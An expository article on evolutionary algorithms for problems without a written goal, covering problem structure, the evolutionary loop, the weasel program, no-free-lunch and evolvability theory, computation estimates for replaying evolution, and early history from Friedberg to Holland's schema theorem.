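# Evolutionary machine learning for problems whose goals cannot be written down in advance

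## Problems without a written goal, and how an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of some of them, and uses a selection rule to choose which candidates to copy again. The candidates can be lists of numbers, drawings, computer programs, robot controllers or neural networks. When they are systems that learn or act, the field is called evolutionary machine learning. Researchers have worked on evolutionary algorithms since the 1950s. Engineers mostly run them with a fitness function, a formula or program that gives each candidate a score.

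The selection rule does not have to be a score. A person can pick the candidates she likes, or a program can keep whichever ones differ most from what came before. For that reason, people often recommend evolutionary algorithms for problems whose goal nobody can state formally, and they point to biological evolution, which produced eyes and wings without a plan. But "nobody can state the goal" covers several different situations, and the recommendation is better for some than for others.

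### Well-defined and ill-structured problems

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy (1956) calls a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. The definition does not require knowing how to find a solution. Opening a bicycle lock after forgetting its combination is therefore a well-defined problem, since one can test any combination by trying it.

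Any mechanical test can run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so McCarthy could define problems mathematically. If fₘ(n) is the output of the m-th Turing machine for input n, a well-defined problem is a pair (m, r), and a solution is any n for which fₘ(n) = r. Solving the problem means working backwards from the output r to an input that produces it. Trying every n in turn is certain to find a solution if one exists, provided the computing time is shared out so that one endless calculation cannot block the rest. But if there is no solution, the search never ends, and even when there is one, the method is far too slow to be practical. McCarthy likened it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. The *Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, contains the same definition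 and the same objection to trying all answers in order.

McCarthy thought the problem with such methods was that they "have no concept of partial success", whereas being able to tell when a candidate is close helps a search greatly. He proposed trying each candidate method on easier problems first, but did not get much further. In a *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), he recalled that the approach had not seemed promising even at the time. His point about closeness is still relevant, because selection cannot guide a search if every candidate but one is equally wrong.

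He also conceded that some worthwhile problems are not well defined in his sense, namely those whose answers are more or less satisfactory, with no way to decide in reasonable time whether an answer can be improved. Even a problem with an exact score can lack a test for whether the search is finished. For example, anyone can measure the length of a delivery van's route, but with enough addresses nobody may be able to tell whether a shorter one exists. Evolutionary algorithms can still be used on such problems, because they only require a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

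Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of the field, listed six marks of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). First, there is a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the moves, including illegal ones it might consider. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it may acquire along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation. A problem that lacks any of these marks is ill-structured.

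Few problems pass this test, and even chess fails it, because the best move is well defined only in principle. In practice, a program maximises an approximate evaluation of the position, and the move that scores highest may not be the move that wins. Designing a house fails almost every part of the test. The client specifies a budget and a number of rooms but has no definite criterion for a good house. Further requirements occur to the architect as the design takes shape (once there is a heating system, the temperature it must maintain becomes a requirement). At any moment the architect is working on a small problem with a clear test, but the set of small problems keeps changing, and a later decision can undo an earlier one without anybody noticing. Some requirements never come up at all. Simon observes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright can hardly have intended.

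Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between the two sorts of problem, since problems mostly become well structured while someone is preparing them for a solver. He also concluded that artificial intelligence needs no new kind of mechanism for ill-structured problems, because an ordinary problem solver would do if joined to a large memory that keeps feeding in new requirements. Reed (2016) reviewed the claim after forty years of further research and largely agreed, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. Simon had only a sketch of such a system, not a working mechanical architect, so his optimism was a conjecture. His point about preparation does not depend on that conjecture, and it also applies to evolutionary algorithms, because somebody still has to decide how to represent the candidates and what will count in their favour.

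### Four cases

A person who says that a problem has no objective function may have any of four situations in mind.

Sometimes the goal is known and a test for it exists, but nobody knows the solution. The forgotten bicycle lock is a clear example. The delivery round also belongs here, for practical purposes, because its score is exact. People confuse this case with the others because an unknown answer can feel like an unknown goal.

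People can also judge some things that they cannot write a test for. A cook adjusting a soup can taste it and say whether it is better than the last version, and other people at the table will often agree, but she could not write a formula in salt, acid and cooking time that sorts good soups from bad. Her ability to compare versions may still be enough for selection.

In other problems someone can write a test, but following it misleads the search. Suppose a driver wants to reach a house on the far bank of a river and steers to reduce the straight-line distance. He ends up at the water's edge, a hundred metres from the door, while the bridge is several kilometres back the way he came. Such a problem is called deceptive, because candidates that score better lead the search away from the solution. Distance by road would be a better guide, but he cannot compute it without already knowing the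 way. Simon's chess program has a related problem. The driver would recognise the right house on arrival, but the program's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for winning, so even its highest value may not be what anyone wanted.

Finally, there may be no goal before the process begins. A child playing with bricks might build a tower, decide to turn it into a castle, and then see that the castle needs a gate. Simon reports a similar case from Walter Reitman's study of a composer, where the main requirement at the outset was that the piece be a fugue and nearly all the others arose during the composing. The child starts without even that requirement, so nobody can say that the child has failed, and it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

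Different selection rules suit these situations. An automatic test is enough for locks and delivery rounds, while soup needs a taster to choose. Where scores mislead, a search can reward novelty or variety instead. Where there is no goal beforehand, candidates can face opponents, changing surroundings or the need to survive. It is natural to cover the methods in this order, from a fully written goal to none. A problem can also move along this order. If enough people rate enough soups, someone can train a program to predict the ratings, which replaces the taster's judgement with an automatic score that has the faults of a proxy.

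### The loop

The methods share the same underlying scheme. *Evolutionary Computing*, by Eiben and Schoenauer, sets it out in about ten lines and classes it as generate-and-test, or trial and error. A delivery round with 20 addresses can illustrate the scheme. The addresses can be visited in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders.

The designer first chooses an encoding, which is a way to write a candidate down. For the van, it can be a list of the addresses in driving order. The encoded description that the algorithm copies and varies is the genotype, and the working system or behaviour that results from it is the phenotype, here the actual drive. The list describes the drive almost directly, but the link between genotype and phenotype can be much less direct. *The Blind Watchmaker* (Dawkins, 1986) describes a program that grows branching figures from nine numbers. One number sets how many times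 the branches divide, while others alter angles and lengths. A child figure inherits its parent's nine numbers, with one changed by 1, and grows its own shape from them, so a small change in the genotype can alter the whole figure.

The encoding also limits what can appear. All of Dawkins's figures have matching left and right halves because he built that symmetry into the drawing rule, partly in the hope of getting animal-like shapes. Selection could not have produced a lopsided figure. A designer who cannot state a goal may still have built much of it into the encoding.

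The next step is to create an initial population of, say, 100 randomly ordered lists, though a designer who already has some decent routes can include them. The fitness function then evaluates each list by adding up its kilometres, and shorter is better. Writing a good fitness function is harder than it sounds, because it has to guide the search as well as define the aim. Suppose a manager wants a staff rota without overloaded hours. If the score is just the height of the worst peak, a rota that removes four lesser peaks scores no better. Counting how many peaks exceed an acceptable level, and for how long, gives credit for progress. When no fitness function is available, the evaluation step has to change, and a different evaluator, such as a person or a model trained on people's choices, is needed.

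Selection then picks the parents. It can take only the top few candidates, or it can use a lottery that gives better candidates better odds. Designers often prefer the lottery because a poor route may contain one excellent stretch. Variation makes new candidates from the parents. A mutation might swap two addresses in a list. Recombination might copy a run of addresses from one parent and add the rest in the order the other parent visits them. Classical operators like these are blind, meaning they contain no information about which change would be an improvement.

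In the last step, replacement, the algorithm evaluates the new routes and uses some of them to replace old ones. If it always keeps the best route found so far, the best score never gets worse, but the population may fill up early with near-copies of one passable route. The cycle then repeats until a route is good enough or time runs out.

An evolutionary algorithm differs from random guessing because each round starts from the results of the one before. That helps only if good candidates tend to have better ones near them. If all candidates score the same except for one small group of much better ones, the early rounds give the algorithm nothing to build on, and it has no advantage over random guessing.

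### The weasel program

Dawkins wrote a small program to show how large the advantage can be. Its task is to produce the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, from *Hamlet*, which has 28 characters counting spaces. Each character can be any of 27 symbols (the capital letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. In *The “Weasel” Saga*, a mathematical commentary on the program, Elsberry calculates what random typing would achieve. A random string has about one character right on average (28/27). A computer trying a billion strings a second would take more than 3.7 × 10²³ years on average to produce the line, and the universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old.

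The program instead begins with one random string and copies it many times, with a small chance of error at each character. It compares the copies with the target phrase, keeps the one that matches in the most places, and repeats the process with that copy. Dawkins calls this cumulative selection, as opposed to the single-step selection of random typing. His three runs reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

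He did not record how many copies he made per generation or how often they mutated. In the second part of *The “Weasel” Saga*, Elsberry runs a version with 250 copies per generation and a mutation chance of 1 in 27 per character. It had 10 characters right by generation 10, 20 by generation 18 and 25 by generation 27. The last three took until generation 41, by which point the program had examined 10,250 strings, about 36 orders of magnitude fewer than random typing would need.

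The finish is slow because copies that improve on their parent become very rare near the end. If a parent has C characters right and each character mutates with probability μ, Elsberry's formula for the average change from parent to copy reduces to μ × (28/27 − C), which is negative once C reaches 2. With 20 characters right and his mutation rate, the average copy has 0.7 fewer right characters than its parent. Mutation alone therefore ruins the phrase, and all the progress comes from selecting the rare copy that improved. When 27 characters are right, a copy has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of keeping them and correcting the last one, so 250 copies produce the full phrase in roughly one generation out of eight. The program types at random if μ is 1 and never changes the first string if μ is 0.

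The number of generations alone is a poor measure of effort, because generations vary in size. A run in *Simulating Weasel Evolution*, a post on a personal blog, took 1,037 generations, more than 500 of them with 27 characters right. But it made only five copies per generation, so it examined about 5,200 strings, half as many as Elsberry's run.

The weasel program, however, has a written goal. Its target phrase is in the code, so the programmer knows the answer before the run starts, which makes the task easier than opening the bicycle lock with the forgotten combination. The score also guides the search well, because each correct character counts regardless of the others, so nothing in the problem is deceptive. If the program could learn only whether the whole phrase was right or wrong, as the owner of a lock does, it would have no partial success to build on and would do no better than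 random typing. Dawkins warned that the model is "misleading in important ways", including its distant target, because natural selection has no long-term goal and favours only what survives and reproduces at the time.

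## The argument that selection can stand in for a written goal

Natural selection had nothing like the weasel program's target phrase, and many people conclude from its results that artificial selection could produce things nobody knows how to describe. In steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection produced eyes, flight and human intelligence, although no description of them existed beforehand.
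2. All it needed was inherited variation and differences in how many copies each variant left.
3. A computer program can supply both.
4. So artificial selection may produce results that nobody can specify.

The weak reading of the conclusion is that such results are possible given enough time and luck, which is hard to deny. The strong reading is that the method will probably find something people want with the resources they have. People who recommend an evolutionary algorithm for a particular problem usually need the strong reading, and most of the objections apply only to that one.

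### From Turing to open-ended AI

Alan Turing proposed two replacements for a written goal, survival and a person's judgement, in the earliest years of research on machine intelligence. In a 1948 report published only after his death, he described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, "the criterion being survival value" (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming). Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this search would be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a mutation to fix it.

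By the early 1990s engineers were using genetic algorithms, a family of evolutionary algorithms that usually encode candidates as strings of bits, mainly to maximise functions. De Jong, in *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, objected that John Holland had designed them to study adaptation. He gave a very easy example, maximising x² for x between 0 and 4. The population moves quickly towards 4 but never fills up with copies of the best string. After several hundred generations it settles into a balance between selection, which makes the strings more alike, and mutation and recombination, which make them more varied. The best string may never appear, or may vanish a generation after it does. Selection also becomes weak near the top because, for example, a string that scores 99.988 leaves almost as many copies as one that scores 100.

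De Jong preferred Holland's account, in which the algorithm divides a limited number of trials between promising and unexplored regions to collect a high total payoff. An engineer who wants the single best answer has to modify the algorithm, for example by always keeping the best string so far. De Jong therefore separates selection from the search for an optimum, but his basic algorithm still needs a score, because it copies each string in proportion to its payoff.

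Harvey (1997) reached a related view from robotics in *Cognition is not computation; Evolution is not optimisation*. Evolving a complex robot controller takes too long for researchers to start afresh with every new problem, so they have to keep adapting the controllers they already have. A standard optimising algorithm is unsuitable for that unless they adjust it.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman went further in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), arguing that pursuing an ambitious goal gets in the way of achieving it. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats one of their examples, an attempt to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail equally, so the test could not guide selection until something had the intelligence of a child. Clune adds that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by rewarding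 engineers for heating food faster, since the technology came from radar. The intermediate steps towards a great invention often look nothing like it. The same reasoning led Lehman and Stanley to novelty search, an algorithm that ignores the goal and rewards new behaviour.

Clune applies the argument to AI. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the structure of neural networks, how they learn and the environments they train in, with as little hand design as possible. His main evidence that this can work is that Darwinian evolution has already done it. Such an algorithm would keep inventing challenges and solving them, much as gazelles created an opening for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microorganisms that live inside them. He expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these challenges. He writes that "we will know it when we see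 it", so nobody would need to define or measure it beforehand.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) rely less on the biological precedent. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from. They argue that a superhuman AI must be open-ended because it has to go beyond what people already know, and a fixed collection of human writing is unlikely to teach it how. It would need to form hypotheses, test them and build on the results. Evolution is one of four routes they propose, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and the automatic generation of tasks. In the evolutionary route, a language model would both vary the candidates and judge them, since its training data contains a great deal about what people find interesting.

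### A selection rule is itself a specification

All of these proposals drop some part of the written goal, but they keep a selection rule, which somebody has to provide. A rule that rewards novelty requires a measure of difference. Clune's proposal requires a reward for the program that generates environments, and he admits he does not know what that reward should be.

POET, an early step towards his proposal, is an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with simulated robots that cross them. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too hard for all the robots nor too easy for them. That rule doesn't describe a good gait, but it is still a written criterion. The encoding could vary only the hills, the gaps and the height of the tree stumps, so even an endless run would not have produced a door or a swimming pool. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything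 new once its robots can cross every terrain that the encoding allows.

The reply is that a rule for choosing what to copy can be much easier to write than a description of the result. The rule "neither too hard nor too easy" fits on one line, but the thousands of connection strengths in a robot's neural network do not. Similarly, a cook can choose the better of two soups without being able to explain what makes a soup good. This reply supports the claim that nobody has to describe the solution, but not the claim that nobody has to specify anything. It also leaves open how well a rule about difficulty matches what the designer hoped to get.

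In nature, whatever leaves more descendants in its current surroundings becomes more common. This is a selection rule too, although nobody wrote it. In a simulation, a programmer has to build the surroundings, so the programmer's decisions about food, obstacles and rivals act as a selection rule even if no code calculates a score.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation in 1997. They considered every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. Let f be one such assignment, a a search algorithm that never tests the same candidate twice, m the number of candidates it tests, and d the list of scores it sees. The theorem states that

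Σ P(d | f, m, a), summed over all f,

is the same for every algorithm a. Averaged over all possible problems, therefore, an evolutionary algorithm does no better than random guessing, or than an algorithm that deliberately moves away from good candidates.

To see why, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. If an algorithm tests A and gets a 0, four assignments remain. B and C each score 1 in two of those, so the algorithm has the same chance of finding a 1 whichever it tests next.

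The usual reply is that real problems are not representative of all possible ones. In most possible ways of assigning scores to candidates, a candidate's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores, but in the delivery round, swapping two addresses usually gives a route of similar length. The evolution of eyes shows that the world contained enough structure of this kind for selection to use. However, anyone who gives this reply can no longer recommend evolution for unspecified problems in general, and has to say what structure a problem needs.

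Structure also helps other methods. De Jong accepts that evolutionary optimisers often lose to methods designed for a particular class of functions, and attributes their advantage to how little they assume. Even that advantage needs to be checked against simple methods. In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg tested random hill climbing, which keeps one candidate and accepts random changes that do not make it worse. It matched or beat genetic algorithms that other researchers had designed for two problems, learning a logical function with 11 inputs and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Both problems have exact scores, so the result is not evidence about cases where a person has to choose. The theorem has a similar limit. It assumes that every candidate has a fixed score, but a candidate's novelty depends on what came before it,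 and its success in a contest depends on its opponents.

### Which problems selection can solve

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, offers a mathematical account of what selection can and cannot reach with realistic resources. An organism faces n conditions, x₁ to xₙ, each either +1 or −1 (for instance, whether a given protein is present). An ideal function f gives the best response, again +1 or −1, to every combination of conditions. The organism's actual responses follow some function r, and its performance is

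Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x), summed over all combinations x,

where D(x) is how often combination x occurs. Performance is 1 if r always agrees with the ideal, −1 if it always disagrees, and 0 if it agrees half the time.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited set of variants of r, and each variant's performance is measured on a random sample of conditions. A variant counts as beneficial if its measured performance beats r's by at least a tolerance t, and as neutral if it is within t of r's. If any variants are beneficial, one of them, picked at random, becomes the next r. Otherwise, a neutral variant does.

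A class of ideal functions is evolvable over the distribution D if one encoding and mutation scheme works for every f in the class, from any starting point and for any error ε above zero. To work, the scheme must achieve performance above 1 − ε with probability greater than 1 − ε, and the numbers of variants, samples and generations must grow only polynomially with n and 1/ε. The polynomial limit excludes brute force. With 100 conditions, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

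Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. A monotone conjunction responds with +1 only if every condition on some list is +1. Suppose the list is x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the organism begins by always responding +1. It is wrong in seven cases out of eight, so its performance is −0.75. Adding x₁ to its own list raises this to 0.25, then adding x₂ raises it to 0.75, and adding x₃ raises it to 1. Adding the irrelevant x₄ at the start would also help, raising performance to 0, but later mutations can remove it. Mutations that add, delete or swap one condition give only about n² variants to test. Valiant also proves that every real improvement is larger than roughly (ε/dn)² for a constant d, so a polynomial number of samples is enough to detect it.

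Valiant shows that parity functions, by contrast, are not evolvable with any encoding when all combinations of conditions are equally common. The proof uses an earlier result by Michael Kearns about learning from statistics. A parity function responds with +1 if an odd number of the conditions on its list are +1. If the true list is x₁, x₃ and x₄, an organism that has x₁ and x₃ agrees with it exactly half the time, and so does one that has only x₂. Every wrong list has a performance of 0, so, as with the bicycle lock, there is no credit for being close, and with 30 conditions there are about a billion lists. Selection on total performance discards the information in individual examples. A program that can look at them learns parity easily, because each example gives an equation about which conditions are on the list, and enough equations determine it.

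Vitaly Feldman later proved that a class of functions is evolvable in this model if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries alone. In such a query, the learner proposes a function φ and receives an estimate of the average of f(x)φ(x), which measures how well φ agrees overall with the ideal function f. Every evolvable class can be learned this way because selection compares variants only by their overall agreement with f. For the converse, Feldman constructed mutation schemes that carry out a learner's queries and record the answers in the genotype. Changing the variation operator therefore cannot make parity evolvable as long as total performance is the only feedback.

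With these results, a researcher can say precisely that selection suits a class of problems, provided they state the possible ideal functions and how often each combination of conditions occurs. The results also show that something other than a vague goal makes a problem suitable, since conjunctions and parities are equally easy to write down but only conjunctions are evolvable.

But the theory assumes a fixed ideal function, f, whose existence is in dispute. The organism does not know f, but f determines the reward for each of its responses. The theory therefore fits problems where the test is known and the answer is not. It may also fit the soup example, if the tasters' preferences stay the same. It cannot show whether selection works when no response is correct beforehand, because performance would then be undefined. Valiant chose a target deliberately, because earlier accounts based on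 competition and survival had not explained which mechanisms can evolve with feasible resources. He suggests that evolution as a whole consists of many stages, each with a target that the environment and previous stages happen to have made evolvable. His theorems apply within a stage and do not predict which targets will arise.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Even a reachable result may take too much computation to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of human intelligence on a computer. An engineer with electric power can skip much of biological history, such as the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, so they counted only the activity of nervous systems. They assumed that testing a candidate would mean simulating its brain.

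The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to include other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Adding more detail could multiply the realistic figure by up to 10,000, and modeling neurons in groups could divide the simple figure by up to 1,000. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing speed by 10⁹.

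Their result is between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their own inputs give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶, and they thought even a century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough. A machine 100,000 times faster would still be ten orders of magnitude below 10³¹.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that natural selection is a very wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of it acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Larger brains use more energy and delay maturity, so they are often selected against. An engineer could avoid this waste and use a simple artificial world. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to estimate it.

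This reply creates a difficulty for the original argument. One way it suggests to reduce computation is a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, which someone would have to write. Clune, however, favours open-ended evolution partly because he doubts that anyone can define intelligence or turn it into a score that does not mislead the search. An engineer who does not know what to select for cannot tell which parts of natural history were unnecessary. Some shortcuts remain, such as not repeating lethal mutations, but the search is likely to need the most computation where the goal is least clear.

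### Whether evolution was lucky

The estimate assumes that a planet like Earth usually produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people cannot infer this from their own existence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asked the question would live on a planet where it had. Because of this observer-selection effect, the existence of human intelligence does not show how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

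How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Heads then has a probability of 100/101, because only one person in a hundred would have such a room under tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn about your room, and equally likely afterwards.

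If someone starts out undecided between easy and extremely hard evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Some people take that as a reason to reject the assumption. Under self-sampling alone, estimates of how hard evolution is depend on facts that observers were not bound to find.

Some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore cannot be astronomically hard. However, the nervous system itself may have been a rare accident, since it evolved only once, and only one lineage has reached human-level intelligence.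 Flight supports the argument better, because birds, bats and insects all evolved it separately. Eyes also evolved in many lineages, though these shared some inherited genes and proteins.

The timing of intelligence on Earth provides more evidence. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence evolved on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so this early is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, which is roughly 21% for seven hard steps but less than one in a billion for a hundred. A long sequence of hard steps is therefore unlikely, although a few steps could each have been arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer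 selection weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it.

### Getting what was wanted

Even if artificial selection is practical and produces something as impressive as an eye, the result may not be what anyone wanted. Evolution did not set out to make eyes. People picked the eye as an example afterwards, from a range of products that also includes parasites such as tapeworms. Biological evolution therefore shows that undirected selection can produce impressive things, but not that it will produce the particular thing someone needs.

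Clune answers that people can recognise what they want when they see it. This is often true, and it can be enough if the search finds the right thing and somebody has time to look through the rest. But people can only judge what they can see. An engineer can see that an evolved robot walks, but not whether it will keep walking on ice. Similarly, someone can recognise general intelligence in a system without knowing what the system will do with it, which raises safety problems as well as practical ones.

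Hughes and colleagues want to guide the search while it runs. They warn that an open-ended system applied to all of mathematics or all proteins might get lost among obscure theorems and useless molecules. They suggest keeping people involved, or using a language model inside the system as a stand-in for a human observer. Either would bring results closer to what people want by restoring something like the experimenter's judgement in Turing's 1950 proposal. Using a language model to judge what is interesting would itself be relying on a proxy. Hughes and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness. People can guide it only while they understand, at least in part, what it produces.

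## How evolutionary algorithms developed, from the 1950s to language models

Turing never carried out his plan to breed a child machine, but by the end of the 1950s several researchers had tried something similar on computers. They disagreed about what to vary, how to select and how precisely someone had to state the goal. In *Evolutionary Computation*, Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) trace most later algorithms to three schools, whose members had little contact with each other until the early 1990s.

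### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg wanted "a machine that can do things without being told precisely how", as The Harvard Crimson quoted him. On an IBM 704 he simulated a very small computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" that checked its output and a "learner" that changed its program. The tasks were simple, such as copying a single bit from one place to another. Each place in Herman's program could hold any of several instructions, and the learner favoured whichever had most often been present when the program succeeded. The learner therefore varied and selected individual instructions. The goal had to be written down in full, because the teacher needed the right output for every input.

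Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Herman took about a thousand times longer to learn than it would have by pure chance. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried several improvements, compared the results with those of machines that did not score their instructions, and concluded that scoring could help. Minsky disagreed, because even the improved machine did slightly worse than chance, and the changes might have helped only by making the search more random.

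He thought the main problem was how the learner assigned credit. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so its own record of successes is a poor guide to its value. The learner also had very little partial success to build on, since most changes left a wrong program just as wrong. Suppose a task has two parts, and a random search needs about 100,000 attempts to get each part right. If the program earns credit only when both parts work at once, the search will need about ten billion attempts.

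### Simulated evolution without a problem to solve

Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician, began his experiments in 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He filled a row of memory cells with small whole numbers and applied a rule that copied them to other cells. A 5, for example, was copied five cells away. When two different numbers landed in the same cell, another rule determined the result, which was sometimes a new number. Groups of numbers that helped each other copy spread along the row, and some could repair themselves after damage, but none performed a useful task. Barricelli had not set a task or scored the numbers, so the only criterion was persistence, as in the digital organisms that other researchers built decades later.

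Alex Fraser, a geneticist in Australia, published simulations in 1957 that look much more like a modern evolutionary algorithm. Each individual was a string of bits that stood for genes. Fraser's program recombined the strings of two parents, calculated a trait from each child's genes and bred from the children with the most suitable values. He wanted to know how the position of genes on a chromosome affects breeding, so an easy, arbitrary goal was enough. The same program could have searched for an engineering design if someone had replaced the trait with a measure of the design's quality.

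### Fogel's finite-state machines

Lawrence Fogel saw evolution as a way to create artificial intelligence, and he considered prediction central to intelligence. In the 1960s he evolved finite-state machines, which are simple devices that are in one of a few states at any time. Each incoming symbol makes the machine produce an output and move to another state, according to a table. Mutation could change an output, redirect a move, add or delete a state, or change the starting state. A machine's score depended on how well its outputs predicted the next symbol in a sequence, and the better predictors became parents.

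This arrangement gives partial credit, since a machine that predicts 60% of the symbols is better than one that predicts 55%. The designer doesn't need to know the rule behind the sequence, but still has to choose how much each correct prediction counts. In one trial the machines read through the whole numbers in order and predicted whether the next one would be prime. Each correct prediction earned a point, with a small deduction for every state in the machine. After about 200 numbers, the best machine had a single state and always predicted "not prime". It was right about 82% of the time by the end of the run, and would have done better on a longer run because primes become rarer. Fogel's group then offered a larger reward for correctly predicting primes.

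### Evolution strategies and the one-fifth rule

In Berlin in the 1960s, the students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel tried to reduce the drag on a hinged plate in a wind tunnel. They changed the angles of its joints at random and kept a change if the measured drag fell. Schwefel later applied the same idea to a nozzle for a mixture of steam and water, which he assembled from interchangeable metal rings. The goal was clear, but nobody had a usable theory of the flow, so he could judge a design only by building and measuring it. The best nozzle had a series of odd bulges that no engineer had proposed, and its efficiency was nearly 80%, compared with about 55% at the start.

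Their method, the evolution strategy, originally had one parent and one child. It represents a design as a list of numbers, adds a random amount to each number to make the child, and keeps the better of the two. The typical size of these random amounts is called the step size, σ. Very small steps improve on the parent nearly half the time, but only slightly, while very large steps could improve on it a lot but hardly ever do. A good step size lies in between, and it usually has to shrink as the search approaches a peak.

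Rechenberg calculated the success rate that gives the fastest progress in two idealised cases with many variables. It was about 27% on a smooth round hill and 18% in a narrow corridor that slopes upwards. From this he derived the one-fifth success rule, which increases the mutation size σ if more than a fifth of recent mutations were improvements and reduces it if fewer were. In Schwefel's version for a design with ten numbers, the program counts the successes among the last 100 mutations after every ten mutations. If there were fewer than 20, it multiplies σ by 0.85, and if there were more than 20, it divides σ by 0.85. The only information the rule needs about the problem is which of two designs is better.

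Schwefel later put the step sizes into the genotype, so each candidate inherits and mutates its own. As Bäck and colleagues explain, the program should mutate the step size before using it to change the design. Otherwise a good design can pass on a bad step size that had no part in producing it. Strategies with many parents also came into use. Some let parents compete with their children, while others discard every parent, even one that is better than all its children, because a temporary loss may help the search leave a minor peak.

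An evolution strategy with several parents can make a child by averaging them. In theoretical work on the round hill, this sped up the search in proportion to the number of parents averaged. Bäck and colleagues report that Hans-Georg Beyer explained the speedup by the tendency of the harmful parts of different mutations to cancel out, which he called genetic repair. This idea became relevant again when researchers applied evolution strategies to language models.

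### Genetic algorithms and the schema theorem

John Holland's standard genetic algorithm copies strings of bits in proportion to their scores, so the designer has to supply a positive number for every candidate, whereas Rechenberg's rule requires only a comparison. To combine two parents, the algorithm cuts both at the same random point and joins the left part of one to the right part of the other. Holland treated mutation as a minor operator that occasionally flips a bit.

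His schema theorem describes how patterns of bits spread. A schema H is a pattern such as 1\*\*0, in which the asterisks can be either 0 or 1. If m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that fit the pattern, then the expected number in the next generation satisfies

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H)/f̄) · [1 − p_c · δ(H)/(L − 1) − p_m · o(H)].

Here f(H) is the average score of the strings that fit the pattern, and f̄ is the average score of the whole population. L is the length of a string, δ(H) is the distance between the outermost fixed bits, and o(H) is the number of fixed bits. The chance that two parents recombine is p_c, and the chance that any one bit mutates is p_m. The bracket accounts for the chance that recombination or mutation breaks up the pattern.

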